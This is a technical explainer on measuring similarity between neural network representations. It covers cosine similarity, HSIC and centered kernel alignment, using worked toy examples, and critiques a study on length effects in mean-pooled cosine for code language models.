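# HSIC and Cosine Similarity as Measures for Comparing Neural Representations

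## Activations, paired examples and three questions about similarity

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. The list of a layer's activations on an input is the layer's representation of that input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared representations to find out whether networks of the same design learn similar representations when training starts from different random weights, which layers correspond in two networks of different designs, and how much the training data affects the representations.

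Cosine similarity compares two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from -1 to 1. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) compares two sets of activations over the same examples. Gretton and colleagues proposed it in 2005 as a test of statistical independence. For neural networks, most people use its normalised form, centered kernel alignment (CKA).

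### The activation matrix

An activation matrix X contains the activations of one layer of a network on n inputs. It has n rows, one per example, and p columns, one per unit. A second layer, in the same network or another, gives a second matrix Y.

Suppose the inputs are four one-word film reviews, and that two layers, each in its own network, have two units apiece. The numbers are invented:

| Review | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
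|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | -2 | 4 | 4 | -2 |
| weak | -1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| superb | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In X, unit 1 tracks how favourable the review is and unit 2 tracks how strongly worded it is. Y has the same two units in the opposite order.

In language models, an "example" is often a token (a word or piece of a word) rather than a whole input. The matrices in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) have one row per token position, with one matrix for each of 11 sites in every layer. Some papers transpose the matrix. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) puts units in rows and inputs in columns, which changes only the notation.

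The rows of X and Y must be paired, so row 3 of each must come from the same input. The columns need not correspond, and one matrix may have more of them than the other. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) define their comparisons this way in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) builds the same asymmetry between rows and columns into a statistical model that also covers brain recordings. In that model, both systems receive the same inputs, but the neurons of each are a separate random draw.

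### Why units have no shared numbering

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this among the basic symmetries of neural networks. A hidden layer of m units can be reordered in m! ways, and the counts multiply across layers, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) sets out for simple feedforward networks. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and two such layers together have about 13 trillion.

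Training can settle on any of these orderings, so "unit 7" in one network has no special relation to "unit 7" in another. Reordering the units does not always make them match. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tested this on four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. It paired each unit of one network with the unit of another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had only about 0.3, even though several units could share a partner. Some features had no single-unit counterpart in the other network.

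Layers within one network, however, can share a coordinate system. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so position 7 of this vector refers to the same axis before and after the block.

### Direction, arrangement and information

"Are these two representations similar?" can mean at least three things, and the film reviews give a different answer to each.

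**Do two vectors point the same way?** This question is about direction. For "awful", the two vectors are (-2, 4) and (4, -2), and their cosine is -0.8. The other three reviews give -1, 1 and 0.8. The average over the four is exactly 0, although Y is just X with its columns swapped. Comparing directions makes sense when both vectors use the same coordinates. For example, researchers can add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses cosine to check how well such a vector matches the individual activation differences it is meant to summarise.

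**Do two layers arrange the same examples in the same pattern?** To answer this, we first compare the examples within each layer. In X, "awful" is at distance √10 from "weak" and 4 from "superb". These distances are the same in Y, as are those between all other pairs, so the arrangement is identical even though the average cosine is 0. Conversely, doubling only the vector for "superb" in X keeps every review's cosine with its old vector at 1 but increases the distance between "superb" and "good" from √10 to √58.

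**Does one set of activations carry information about the other?** This example uses only unit 1 of each layer, which has the values -2, -1, 1, 2 in X and 4, 1, 1, 4 in Y. The arrangements disagree badly, since "awful" and "superb" are the two most distant reviews in X but have the same value in Y. Still, the X value fully determines the Y value, which is its square. The Y value only partly determines the X value, since a 4 rules out two of the four reviews but could belong to either "awful" or "superb".

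### Invariance: which changes should leave the score alone

A measure is invariant to a change if the score stays the same whenever someone makes that change to either representation. In symbols, a measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if m(X, Y) = m(φ(X), ψ(Y)) for all φ and ψ in the group. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, distinguish six groups:

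| Change | Formula | Distances between examples | Angles between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | XP, with P a permutation matrix | same | same |
| Rotation or reflection (orthogonal transformation) | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | same | same |
| Uniform rescaling (isotropic scaling) | aX, with a > 0 | all multiplied by a | same |
| Shift (translation) | add one vector b to every row | same | change |
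| Invertible linear transformation | XA, with A invertible | change | change |
| Affine transformation | XA, then add b to every row | change | change |

Given the earlier argument about numbering, hardly anyone disputes the first row for networks trained separately, but people have disagreed about the fifth. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a measure should be invariant to any invertible linear transformation, because the next layer can undo it. If activations X feed into weights W, then XA feeding into A⁻¹W produces the same result. In the example, halving unit 2 of X and doubling its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream.

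Kornblith and colleagues objected to invariance under all invertible linear maps on two grounds. First, they proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and no example's vector is a linear combination of the others, then some invertible linear map carries the layer's activation matrix onto any other matrix of the same size with the same property. A measure invariant to all such maps must therefore give every one of these layers the same score. This can happen in practice because convolutional networks can have more units in a layer than there are images in the training set. Second, scale carries information. Networks trained from different starting weights have similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and a measure with full linear invariance would treat a match in those directions the same as a match in directions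 with little variation. They chose invariance only to orthogonal transformations and uniform rescaling.

The right choice still depends on the representation. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". The axes would lose these meanings if the embeddings were rotated.

### Covariance, independence and centring

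Covariance is the simplest way to ask whether two units vary together. For two columns a and b with averages ā and b̄, it is

cov(a, b) = (1/(n - 1)) Σᵢ (aᵢ - ā)(bᵢ - b̄).

Covariance is positive when two variables tend to be above average on the same examples and negative when one tends to be above average where the other is below. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which removes the units of measurement.

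For unit 1 of X and unit 1 of Y, the averages are 0 and 2.5, and the four products are -3, 1.5, -1.5 and 3. These sum to zero, so the covariance is zero even though one column determines the other. Covariance measures only the linear part of a relationship, and this relationship is a parabola.

Statistical independence is the stronger condition. Two variables are independent when their joint probabilities are the products of the separate ones:

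p(a, b) = p(a) p(b) for all values a and b.

We treat the four reviews as the whole population, each equally likely. X is -2 with probability 1/4, and Y is 4 with probability 1/2. If X and Y were independent, these values would occur together with probability 1/8. They occur together with probability 1/4, so X and Y are dependent.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) states that variables are independent exactly when all bounded continuous functions of them are uncorrelated. Zero covariance between the raw numbers is only one of infinitely many checks. Squaring the X column before computing the covariance changes the result from 0 to 3.

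Li and colleagues worried that correlation might miss some forms of dependence between units, so they repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Centring an activation matrix means subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column, as the covariance formula already does. The column averages in X are 0 and 2.5, so "awful" moves from (-2, 4) to (-2, 1.5) and "superb" from (2, 4) to (2, 1.5). The distances between reviews stay the same, but the angles change. The cosine between "awful" and "superb" is 0.6 before centring, mostly because both have a large value in unit 2, and -0.28 afterwards. Choosing to centre therefore means leaving any offset common to all examples out of the comparison.

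### Kernels and Gram matrices

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two examples and equals a dot product in some feature space, that is, after some fixed mapping of the examples. The mapping can be trivial. The linear kernel is the ordinary dot product:

k(x, x′) = x · x′.

It can also add a coordinate. Suppose we map a single number v, the favourability of a review, to the pair (v, v²). The dot product of two such pairs is vv′ + v²v′², which we can compute from v and v′ without writing out the pairs. Layer X holds exactly these pairs, so its linear kernel is also a curved kernel on unit 1 alone. The parabola that covariance did not detect in the raw numbers is plain in the larger space, where v² is its own coordinate.

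The Gaussian kernel, also known as the RBF kernel, goes much further along this road, with a feature space of infinitely many dimensions:

k(x, x′) = exp(-‖x - x′‖² / (2σ²)).

It equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ = 2, "weak" and "good" in layer X score 0.61, and "awful" and "superb" score 0.14.

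The Gram matrix K is the n by n table of kernel values for all pairs of examples, Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). For the linear kernel it is K = XXᵀ, and for layer X:

| | awful | weak | good | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **awful** | 20 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| **weak** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **good** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **superb** | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

Layer Y has exactly the same table because the Gram matrix is the sum of each unit's contribution, a decomposition that Theiss and colleagues use, and the order of addition does not matter. For example, the entry 12 for "awful" and "superb" is -4 from one unit plus 16 from the other. The size of the table depends only on the number of examples, so we can directly compare the Gram matrices of a layer with 500 units and a layer with 4,000. Neuroscientists call such tables representational similarity matrices.

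Centring works here too, even when we can't write out the feature space. We subtract from each entry its row average and column average, then add back the average of the whole table. For "awful" and "superb" this gives 12 - 10 - 10 + 6.25 = -1.75, which equals the dot product of the two centred vectors.

HSIC is the squared size of the covariance between two variables after a kernel maps each one. Researchers estimate it from two centred Gram matrices. CKA divides HSIC by a normalising term so that the score lies between 0 and 1. Most published comparisons of "HSIC" with cosine similarity actually use CKA, which the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts among the most widely used metrics for neural representations. One exception is *HIDE and Seek* (2025), which applies HSIC itself to the internal representations of language models to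 detect hallucinated answers.

HSIC and CKA also depend on a choice of kernel, which the names alone don't specify. The two kernels in common use are the linear and the Gaussian. Kornblith and colleagues tried both and reported linear CKA unless they said otherwise, whereas *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), which works with unnormalised HSIC, uses a Gaussian kernel by default.

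## Cosine similarity: shared coordinates, shared means and sequence length

For two vectors x and y with p entries each, cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x · y = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ and ‖x‖ = √(Σⱼ xⱼ²).

To compare two layers, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between the layers' vectors for each example and average the results to get the sample-wise cosine. They also use cosine similarity within a single layer to compare the vectors of two words, prompts or concepts.

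### Equal width and a common frame

The dot product multiplies entry j of x by entry j of y. Both vectors therefore need the same number of entries, and entry j has to refer to the same axis in each. Software will raise an error if the numbers of entries differ, but not if the axes do, because the formula returns a number for any two vectors of the same size.

Multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged. Rotating both vectors with the same matrix Q also leaves it unchanged, because (Qx) · (Qy) = x · y. Rotating only one vector changes it, much as swapping the columns did for the film reviews. If a layer with 4,096 units is a randomly rotated copy of another, the cosine for each example will typically be within a few hundredths of zero, since its standard deviation is about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

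Both requirements hold along the residual stream of a transformer. In Llama-2-7B, for example, a token's vector has 4,096 entries at all 32 layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, use this to apply the model's final decoding step to intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. They recover sensible words from about the middle of the network onwards. Because each block adds its output to the existing vector, neighbouring layers will also have a high cosine almost regardless of what the block does. If a block adds a correction at right angles to the old vector and 30% as long, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still 0.96.

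The other common case is comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the axes keep their meaning as long as the weights don't move too far. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) relies on this when it subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that difference to the activations during generation produces text that resembles the fine-tuning data, which would be hard to explain if the two models used different axes.

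Two networks trained separately don't share a coordinate system, and their vectors often differ in number of dimensions, so researchers have to learn a map from one network to the other before comparing their vectors directly. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a small network to do this between pairs of language models, then checked whether the mapped vector for a question was closest to the target model's own vector for that question among 20 candidates. For three pairs of text-generating models, the match was correct in 45 to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance and 5 to 15% with an untrained map of the same design.

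### Rescaled axes

Even within one model, the axes can be partly arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this in recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1), so their cosine is 0. A user with the vector (2, 3) gives them scores of 5 and -1. We can divide the second entry of both items by 10 and multiply the user's second entry by 10 without changing these scores. The items become (1, 0.1) and (1, -0.1), the user becomes (2, 30), and the cosine between the items rises to 0.98. If we rescale the first entry instead, the cosine is -0.98. All three models make the same predictions, but by cosine similarity the items are unrelated in the first, alike in the second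 and opposite in the third.

Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on its objective. Let M be the table of users' past interactions. The models in question approximate M by MABᵀ, where the rows of MA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Both objectives that Steck and colleagues consider minimise the squared error ‖M - MABᵀ‖² plus a penalty on large values:

- λ‖ABᵀ‖², which penalises the product of the two matrices
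- λ(‖MA‖² + ‖B‖²), which penalises users and items separately

Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, leaves ABᵀ and therefore the first objective unchanged, but the cosines depend on D. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero. This rescaling changes the size of each matrix, so the second objective does not allow it. The solution to the second objective is unique up to a rotation, which does not change the cosines.

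Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and learned 50-dimensional vectors. Three reasonable rescalings under the first objective gave very different similarities between items. Their proofs cover only linear models trained with the first objective. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't prove it. They also don't show that the unique cosines under the second objective measure meaning well.

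Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the problem is how people train the vectors. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, as the image-text model CLIP does before computing its loss, rescaling an axis breaks that constraint, so the axes can no longer be rescaled freely. Bouhsine's proof of this has a gap. Scaled to length 1, our two items are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71). Multiplying the first axis by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, -0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. With more items than dimensions, pointing in varied directions, no such rescaling exists, so the conclusion should hold in ordinary use. However, it helps little when comparing hidden activations, because they are normalised after training, and Bouhsine concedes that normalising then can't undo the scaling that training produced.

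*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument to hidden layers, where any invertible linear map can replace D. In the film reviews, halving unit 2 of layer X lowers the cosine between "awful" and "superb" from 0.6 to 0, even though the next layer's weights can undo the halving.

Cosines between activations are not necessarily all arbitrary, for two reasons. First, every block in a residual stream reads the same vector, usually after dividing it by its overall size, and writes back to it, so unequal rescaling of the axes is much harder to undo than in a plain layer. Second, training by gradient descent would not necessarily find an equivalent network, even though one exists. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The scaling of the axes therefore affects training.

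### Label vectors and output probabilities

The last step of a language model has a freedom of a different kind. The model stores one vector uᵢ, called an unembedding, for each token it can output. It takes the dot product of each uᵢ with its final activation h and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h).

Adding the same vector c to every unembedding multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c · h), which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every input, but the cosines between the unembeddings change.

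Adding the same vector to every unembedding can change the cosine between two of them to -1 or 1. For example, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Subtracting their midpoint from every unembedding turns them into (0.5, -0.5) and (-0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of -1. Adding (-2, 1) to the original pair gives (-1, 1) and (-2, 2), with a cosine of 1. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) prove in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, an ICML workshop paper, that shifts like these exist for any two labels in any softmax classifier, including image classifiers, which end in the same softmax step.

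Centring the unembeddings removes this freedom, because a shift moves their average by the same amount. An earlier version of *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) showed that the cosines still don't track the probabilities. Consider three labels with the vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (-10, -10), whose average is already zero. The first two have a cosine of zero, yet for h = (1, 1) the model gives each of them a probability of almost exactly one half. Nielsen also found that fixing the lengths of the vectors doesn't make the cosines track the probabilities.

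Shifting the vectors does change the decisions of a sigmoid classifier, which can assign several labels to one input and assigns label i whenever uᵢ · h is positive. Nielsen and Grivas show that the full set of pairwise cosines between the unembeddings determines which combinations of labels such a classifier can produce. In a softmax classifier, label i outranks label j when (uᵢ - uⱼ) · h is positive, so knowing which rankings are possible requires the cosines between all differences of unembeddings.

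These theorems cover only label vectors, not cosines between hidden activations, and the shift doesn't carry over directly to input embeddings. Some models use the same table for label vectors and input embeddings. Shifting that table would also change the first layer's input, so an equivalent model would need a compensating change there.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues propose the principle behind this criticism, that a similarity measure should ignore any change that leaves the model's output distribution the same. The cosine between raw unembeddings doesn't meet that standard. The shift matters in practice, since *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.518 between a model's unembeddings and their mean. That paper centres the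 unembeddings before normalising them.

### What a shared mean does to cosine

Hidden activations also share a large mean, and this affects cosine more than anything else in this section. Suppose two layers have two units each. In both, the first unit is 10 on every example. The second unit carries all the variation, a in one layer and b in the other:

| Example | x = (10, a) | y = (10, b) | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
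|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | (10, -1) | (10, 1) | 0.98 | -1 |
| 3 | (10, 1) | (10, -1) | 0.98 | -1 |
| 4 | (10, -1) | (10, -1) | 1.00 | 1 |

The sample-wise cosine between the layers averages 0.99, even though a and b are uncorrelated and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The high average comes entirely from the constant 10. Centring removes the constant, and the average falls to 0.

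More generally, suppose that vectors share a mean μ and scatter around it in unrelated directions, at a typical distance s. The expected dot product of two such vectors is ‖μ‖², and each has a squared length of about ‖μ‖² + s², so their cosine is about 1/(1 + r²), where r = s/‖μ‖.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured r in two language models. They first averaged each common token's vector over all its occurrences in a large text collection, then compared these token averages with their overall mean. The last column below applies the formula to their measurements:

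| Model and layer | Length of the mean | Average distance from it | r | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

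In the last layer of GPT-2, two unrelated tokens should therefore have an average cosine of about 0.92. Individual occurrences vary more than the averages do, so their cosines would be somewhat lower. The average cosine also changes a lot with depth, so a rise in raw cosine between layers may only mean that the shared mean has grown. A few units can account for most of the cosine. Adler and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that one of GPT-2's 768 dimensions accounts for about 76% of the expected cosine between two random tokens in the final layer. Adler and colleagues centre before computing every similarity they report.

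This tendency of activations to point in a similar direction is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh described it in transformers in 2019. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reviews one explanation, in which training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare and unused tokens in the same direction and the whole set of vectors drifts with them. In research on this explanation, subtracting the average vector was enough to make the directions almost uniform.

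Cosine similarity depends on which mean one subtracts first. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares the patches of an image with each other and subtracts the mean over that image's own patches. This removes a high baseline that had hidden differences between layers, but it also removes whatever the patches have in common because they show the same scene. Subtracting the mean over the whole dataset would keep what the patches share. The dataset mean is the natural choice for comparing two inputs with each other.

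### Sequence length and "Python proximity"

A model represents a text as one vector per token, so comparing two texts usually means reducing each to a single vector first. The standard method is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) argue that anisotropy makes the cosine similarity of the pooled vectors depend on the lengths of the texts.

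Their derivation treats each token vector as the shared mean plus random noise, hᵢ = μ + σεᵢ, where ε has d independent entries with variance 1. Averaging n tokens leaves μ as it is and shrinks the noise, whose expected squared length becomes σ²d/n. For two independent texts of m and n tokens, the noise terms in the dot product average out to zero and leave ‖μ‖². The squared lengths are ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m and ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. Dividing gives

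cos ≈ 1 / (√(1 + ρ/m) √(1 + ρ/n)), with ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖².

The value rises with both m and n, although the texts have no content in common. Longer texts simply have averages closer to μ.

To check this without a model, they generated random vectors with d = 4096, ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1, which makes ρ about 41. One text in each pair had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and 333. The formula predicts a cosine of 0.709 when both texts have 100 tokens and 0.795 when the second has 333. They report that mean-pooled cosine followed the prediction and that CKA stayed flat.

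The main experiment runs four code-trained language models on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, Mitra and Kumar computed "Python proximity", a measure from a 2025 paper by Yin and colleagues. It is the similarity between Python and another language, minus that language's average similarity to the remaining ones, averaged over the middle layers. Researchers had treated a high value as evidence that code models process other languages by way of Python.

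They then predicted Python proximity from the ratio of the shortest solution's token count to the longest's, the differences in the programs' syntax tree depth, and the share of tokens the programs have in common. The length ratio alone explained 72% of the variance in proximity for CodeLlama-7B, 75% for its Python-specialised version, 67% for CodeLlama-13B and 52% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The other two quantities added at most about one percentage point.

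For CodeLlama-7B, they repeated the analysis with two other measures, neither of which pools the tokens. The coefficients are standardised, so +0.86 means proximity rises by 0.86 standard deviations when the length ratio rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Variance explained | Coefficient of length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled cosine | 0.72 | +0.86 |
| RV coefficient | 0.30 | +0.51 |
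| Linear CKA | 0.13 | -0.37 |

The pattern was weaker in natural language. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for 442 English-French sentence pairs and 33% for 428 English-German pairs, but less than 1% of the variance in CKA. Mitra and Kumar conclude that the similarity between languages is real, that Python and English stood out because of the metric, and that CKA should be the default.

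### Does the formula explain the data?

It seems well established that mean-pooled cosine depends on length in these models. The explanation is less secure, and the first problem is the direction of the effect. Mitra and Kumar write that Python's short token counts inflate its cosine with other languages, but their formula implies the opposite. With the values from their simulation, the expected cosine is 0.75 between a Python program of 100 tokens and a Java program of 150, and 0.79 between two programs of 150 tokens. Shorter programs have a lower expected cosine with all other programs, so Python proximity should be negative and rise towards zero as the lengths become equal. This fits the positive coefficient, but it also means that pooling noise makes Python look less like a hub, so it can't be the reason Python looked like one.

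The formula also depends on the two lengths separately, so the same change in their ratio can raise or lower cosine. In the simulation, the shorter text stays at 100 tokens while the other grows, and cosine rises as the ratio falls from 1 to 0.3. If we instead fix the longer text at 333 tokens and shorten the other from 333 to 100, cosine falls from 0.89 to 0.795 over the same range of ratios.

The simulation is also a poor model of an anisotropic layer. The derivation assumes that the mean is much longer than the noise, but in the simulation the noise is 6.4 times as long as the mean, and two single tokens would have a cosine of only 0.02. For GPT-2's middle layers, the measurements of Adler and colleagues suggest a ρ of about 0.65, perhaps somewhat more for individual tokens. With that value, lengthening one of two 100-token sequences to 333 tokens raises the cosine from 0.994 to 0.996.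 An effect this small could still explain most of the variance if little else varies, because explained variance is a proportion. But the formula doesn't account for the dependence between tokens in a real text or for the content that parallel programs share.

Another mechanism would produce a dependence on the ratio more directly. In many language models, the first token has an enormous activation regardless of which token it is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found this for 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B, the model from which CodeLlama-7B derives. Cárdenas Piepereit saw the effect of this in other models, where mean pooling over all tokens gave cosines of about 1.000 even for random pairs of words, until he left out the first position.

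If S is this first activation, the pooled vector of an n-token text is roughly μ + S/n, so the mixture of μ and S depends on the text's length. Suppose S is at right angles to μ and 100 times as long. The cosine is 1 between two 100-token texts and 0.88 between a 100-token text and a 333-token text, a far larger change than pooling noise would produce at realistic values of ρ. The pooling formula in Mitra and Kumar averages over every token position, so their data may contain this effect. Repeating the analysis without the first token would show how much of the length dependence remains.

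### What the switch to CKA shows

The change from +0.86 to -0.37 is the paper's central result, but the two calculations differ in several ways, any of which could explain it. The cosine uses one pooled vector per program and includes the shared mean. The CKA calculation uses separate token vectors, only for tokens that appear in both programs. CKA as Kornblith and colleagues define it also centres the activations.

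The missing control is centred cosine, which subtracts the layer's mean, pools as before and then computes the cosine. If the length effect vanished, the shared mean would be the cause and there would be no need for CKA. But the effect may well persist. If two parallel programs share some content s, the same derivation applies with s in place of μ, and the cosine still rises with length because longer texts average out more noise. Anisotropy would then not explain the effect, and matching the lengths would be the better remedy. Mitra and Kumar recommend length-matched subsets as a check.

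*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) comes close to this control. It uses length-matched samples of code in different languages, mean-centres their vectors, and compares the cosine similarity of solutions to the same problem with that of randomly mismatched solutions. After length-matching and centring, Python and Ruby were still comparatively close to English descriptions of the problems, although they share relatively few words with those descriptions. Some asymmetry between programming languages therefore remains, but it concerns their closeness to English and doesn't show whether Python is a hub for other code.

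CKA is immune to the problem because centring removes μ. Mitra and Kumar are also wrong to attribute this immunity to invariance under every invertible linear transformation, counting a shift along μ as one. CKA lacks that invariance, which Kornblith and colleagues deliberately avoided, and a shift is not a linear transformation. Mitra and Kumar's printed formula omits centring, and elsewhere they write that linear CKA is not invariant to shifts, which is true only without centring. If they did skip this step, the shared mean would have pushed their CKA values towards 1 as well. They report 0.9997 for Mistral-7B on both language pairs. Even with centring, values that high are weak evidence when they come from the few tokens two sentences share.

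According to Kornblith and colleagues, linear CKA and the RV coefficient are the same quantity, but in the table above they have coefficients of opposite sign, -0.37 and +0.51, on the same model and the same problems. The two calculations must have differed in their preprocessing, perhaps in the centring or the choice of tokens, and that difference was enough to reverse the sign.

Taken at face value, a negative coefficient means that Python proximity falls as lengths become more equal. It doesn't show that Python is an outlier. Whether Python is closer to the other languages than they are to each other depends on the average proximity, which a standardised slope doesn't measure.

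The test on CLIP has a similar problem. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in a caption's cosine with a fixed image of random noise when the caption's vector came from its end-of-text token, and less than 1% with mean pooling. Mitra and Kumar attribute the mean-pooling result to CLIP's low anisotropy, which they say makes ρ small. But ρ is noise divided by shared mean, so it grows as anisotropy falls. For two texts of n tokens, the formula becomes 1/(1 + ρ/n), which stays near 1 when ρ is much smaller than n and near 0 when ρ is much larger. Length matters most when ρ is about equal to n. A very weak shared mean could therefore explain the result by making ρ large, not small as they say. The formula may not apply at all, since it assumes that both vectors come from the same distribution and here one comes from an image.

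Two of the studies that they say need re-examination don't depend on mean-pooled cosine. Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt and argued from the results that Llama-2 passes through English-like states. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the logit lens and steering vectors, computed cosines only between steering vectors, and named differences in token counts as a limitation. The criticism applies more directly to *LinguaMap* (2026), which mean-pools prompts in English and other languages, compares them layer by layer with cosine, and describes the result as robust to differences in tokenisation.

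## HSIC: measuring dependence through kernels

Covariance can be computed between any unit of one layer and any unit of the other, provided both layers processed the same examples. The layers don't need to share the same axes, as they do for the sample-wise cosine. HSIC combines all of these covariances into one number, using either the raw activations or features that a kernel derives from them.

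Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005. Unlike earlier kernel tests of independence, it does not require the user to choose a regularisation setting. They tried it on independent component analysis, which recovers individual signals from their mixtures.

### From one covariance to a table of them

For two numbers x and y, the covariance over a whole population is

cov(x, y) = E[xy] - E[x]E[y],

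where E is the average over the population. Two layers with p and q units have pq such covariances, one for each pairing of a unit in X with a unit in Y. They form the cross-covariance matrix C, and linear HSIC is the sum of its squared entries:

linear HSIC = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

For the film reviews, where Y is X with its columns swapped, the matrix is:

| | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **X, unit 1** | 0 | 3.33 |
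| **X, unit 2** | 3 | 0 |

The squared entries of C add up to 20.1. The average cosine between these layers was 0, but linear HSIC is the same for X and Y as for X and X, because swapping columns only rearranges the entries of C. Rotating either layer changes the entries but not the sum of their squares.

We can get the same number by comparing examples instead of units. Kornblith and colleagues start from the identity

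tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where X and Y are centred, tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and ‖·‖² adds up its squared entries. The left side multiplies each entry of one Gram matrix by the matching entry of the other and adds the products. The right side adds the squared dot products between units. In the film reviews both centred Gram matrices are the same, and their squared entries sum to 181. Dividing by (n - 1)² = 9 gives 20.1 again. Since the left side uses only Gram matrices, we can now substitute any other kernel for the dot product.

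### Covariance after a feature map

Let φ(x) be the feature vector that a kernel k gives x, and ψ(y) the one that a second kernel l gives y. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of x and every feature of y:

HSIC(X, Y) = ‖E[φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y)] - E[φ(x)] ⊗ E[ψ(y)]‖²,

where a ⊗ b is the table of all products aᵢbⱼ. With a Gaussian kernel this table is infinite. Mathematicians call the infinite version of C the cross-covariance operator, and the square root of its summed squares is its Hilbert-Schmidt norm, which gives HSIC its name.

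Multiplying out the square leaves only dot products between features, which are kernel values:

HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(y, y′)] - 2 E[k̄(x) l̄(y)].

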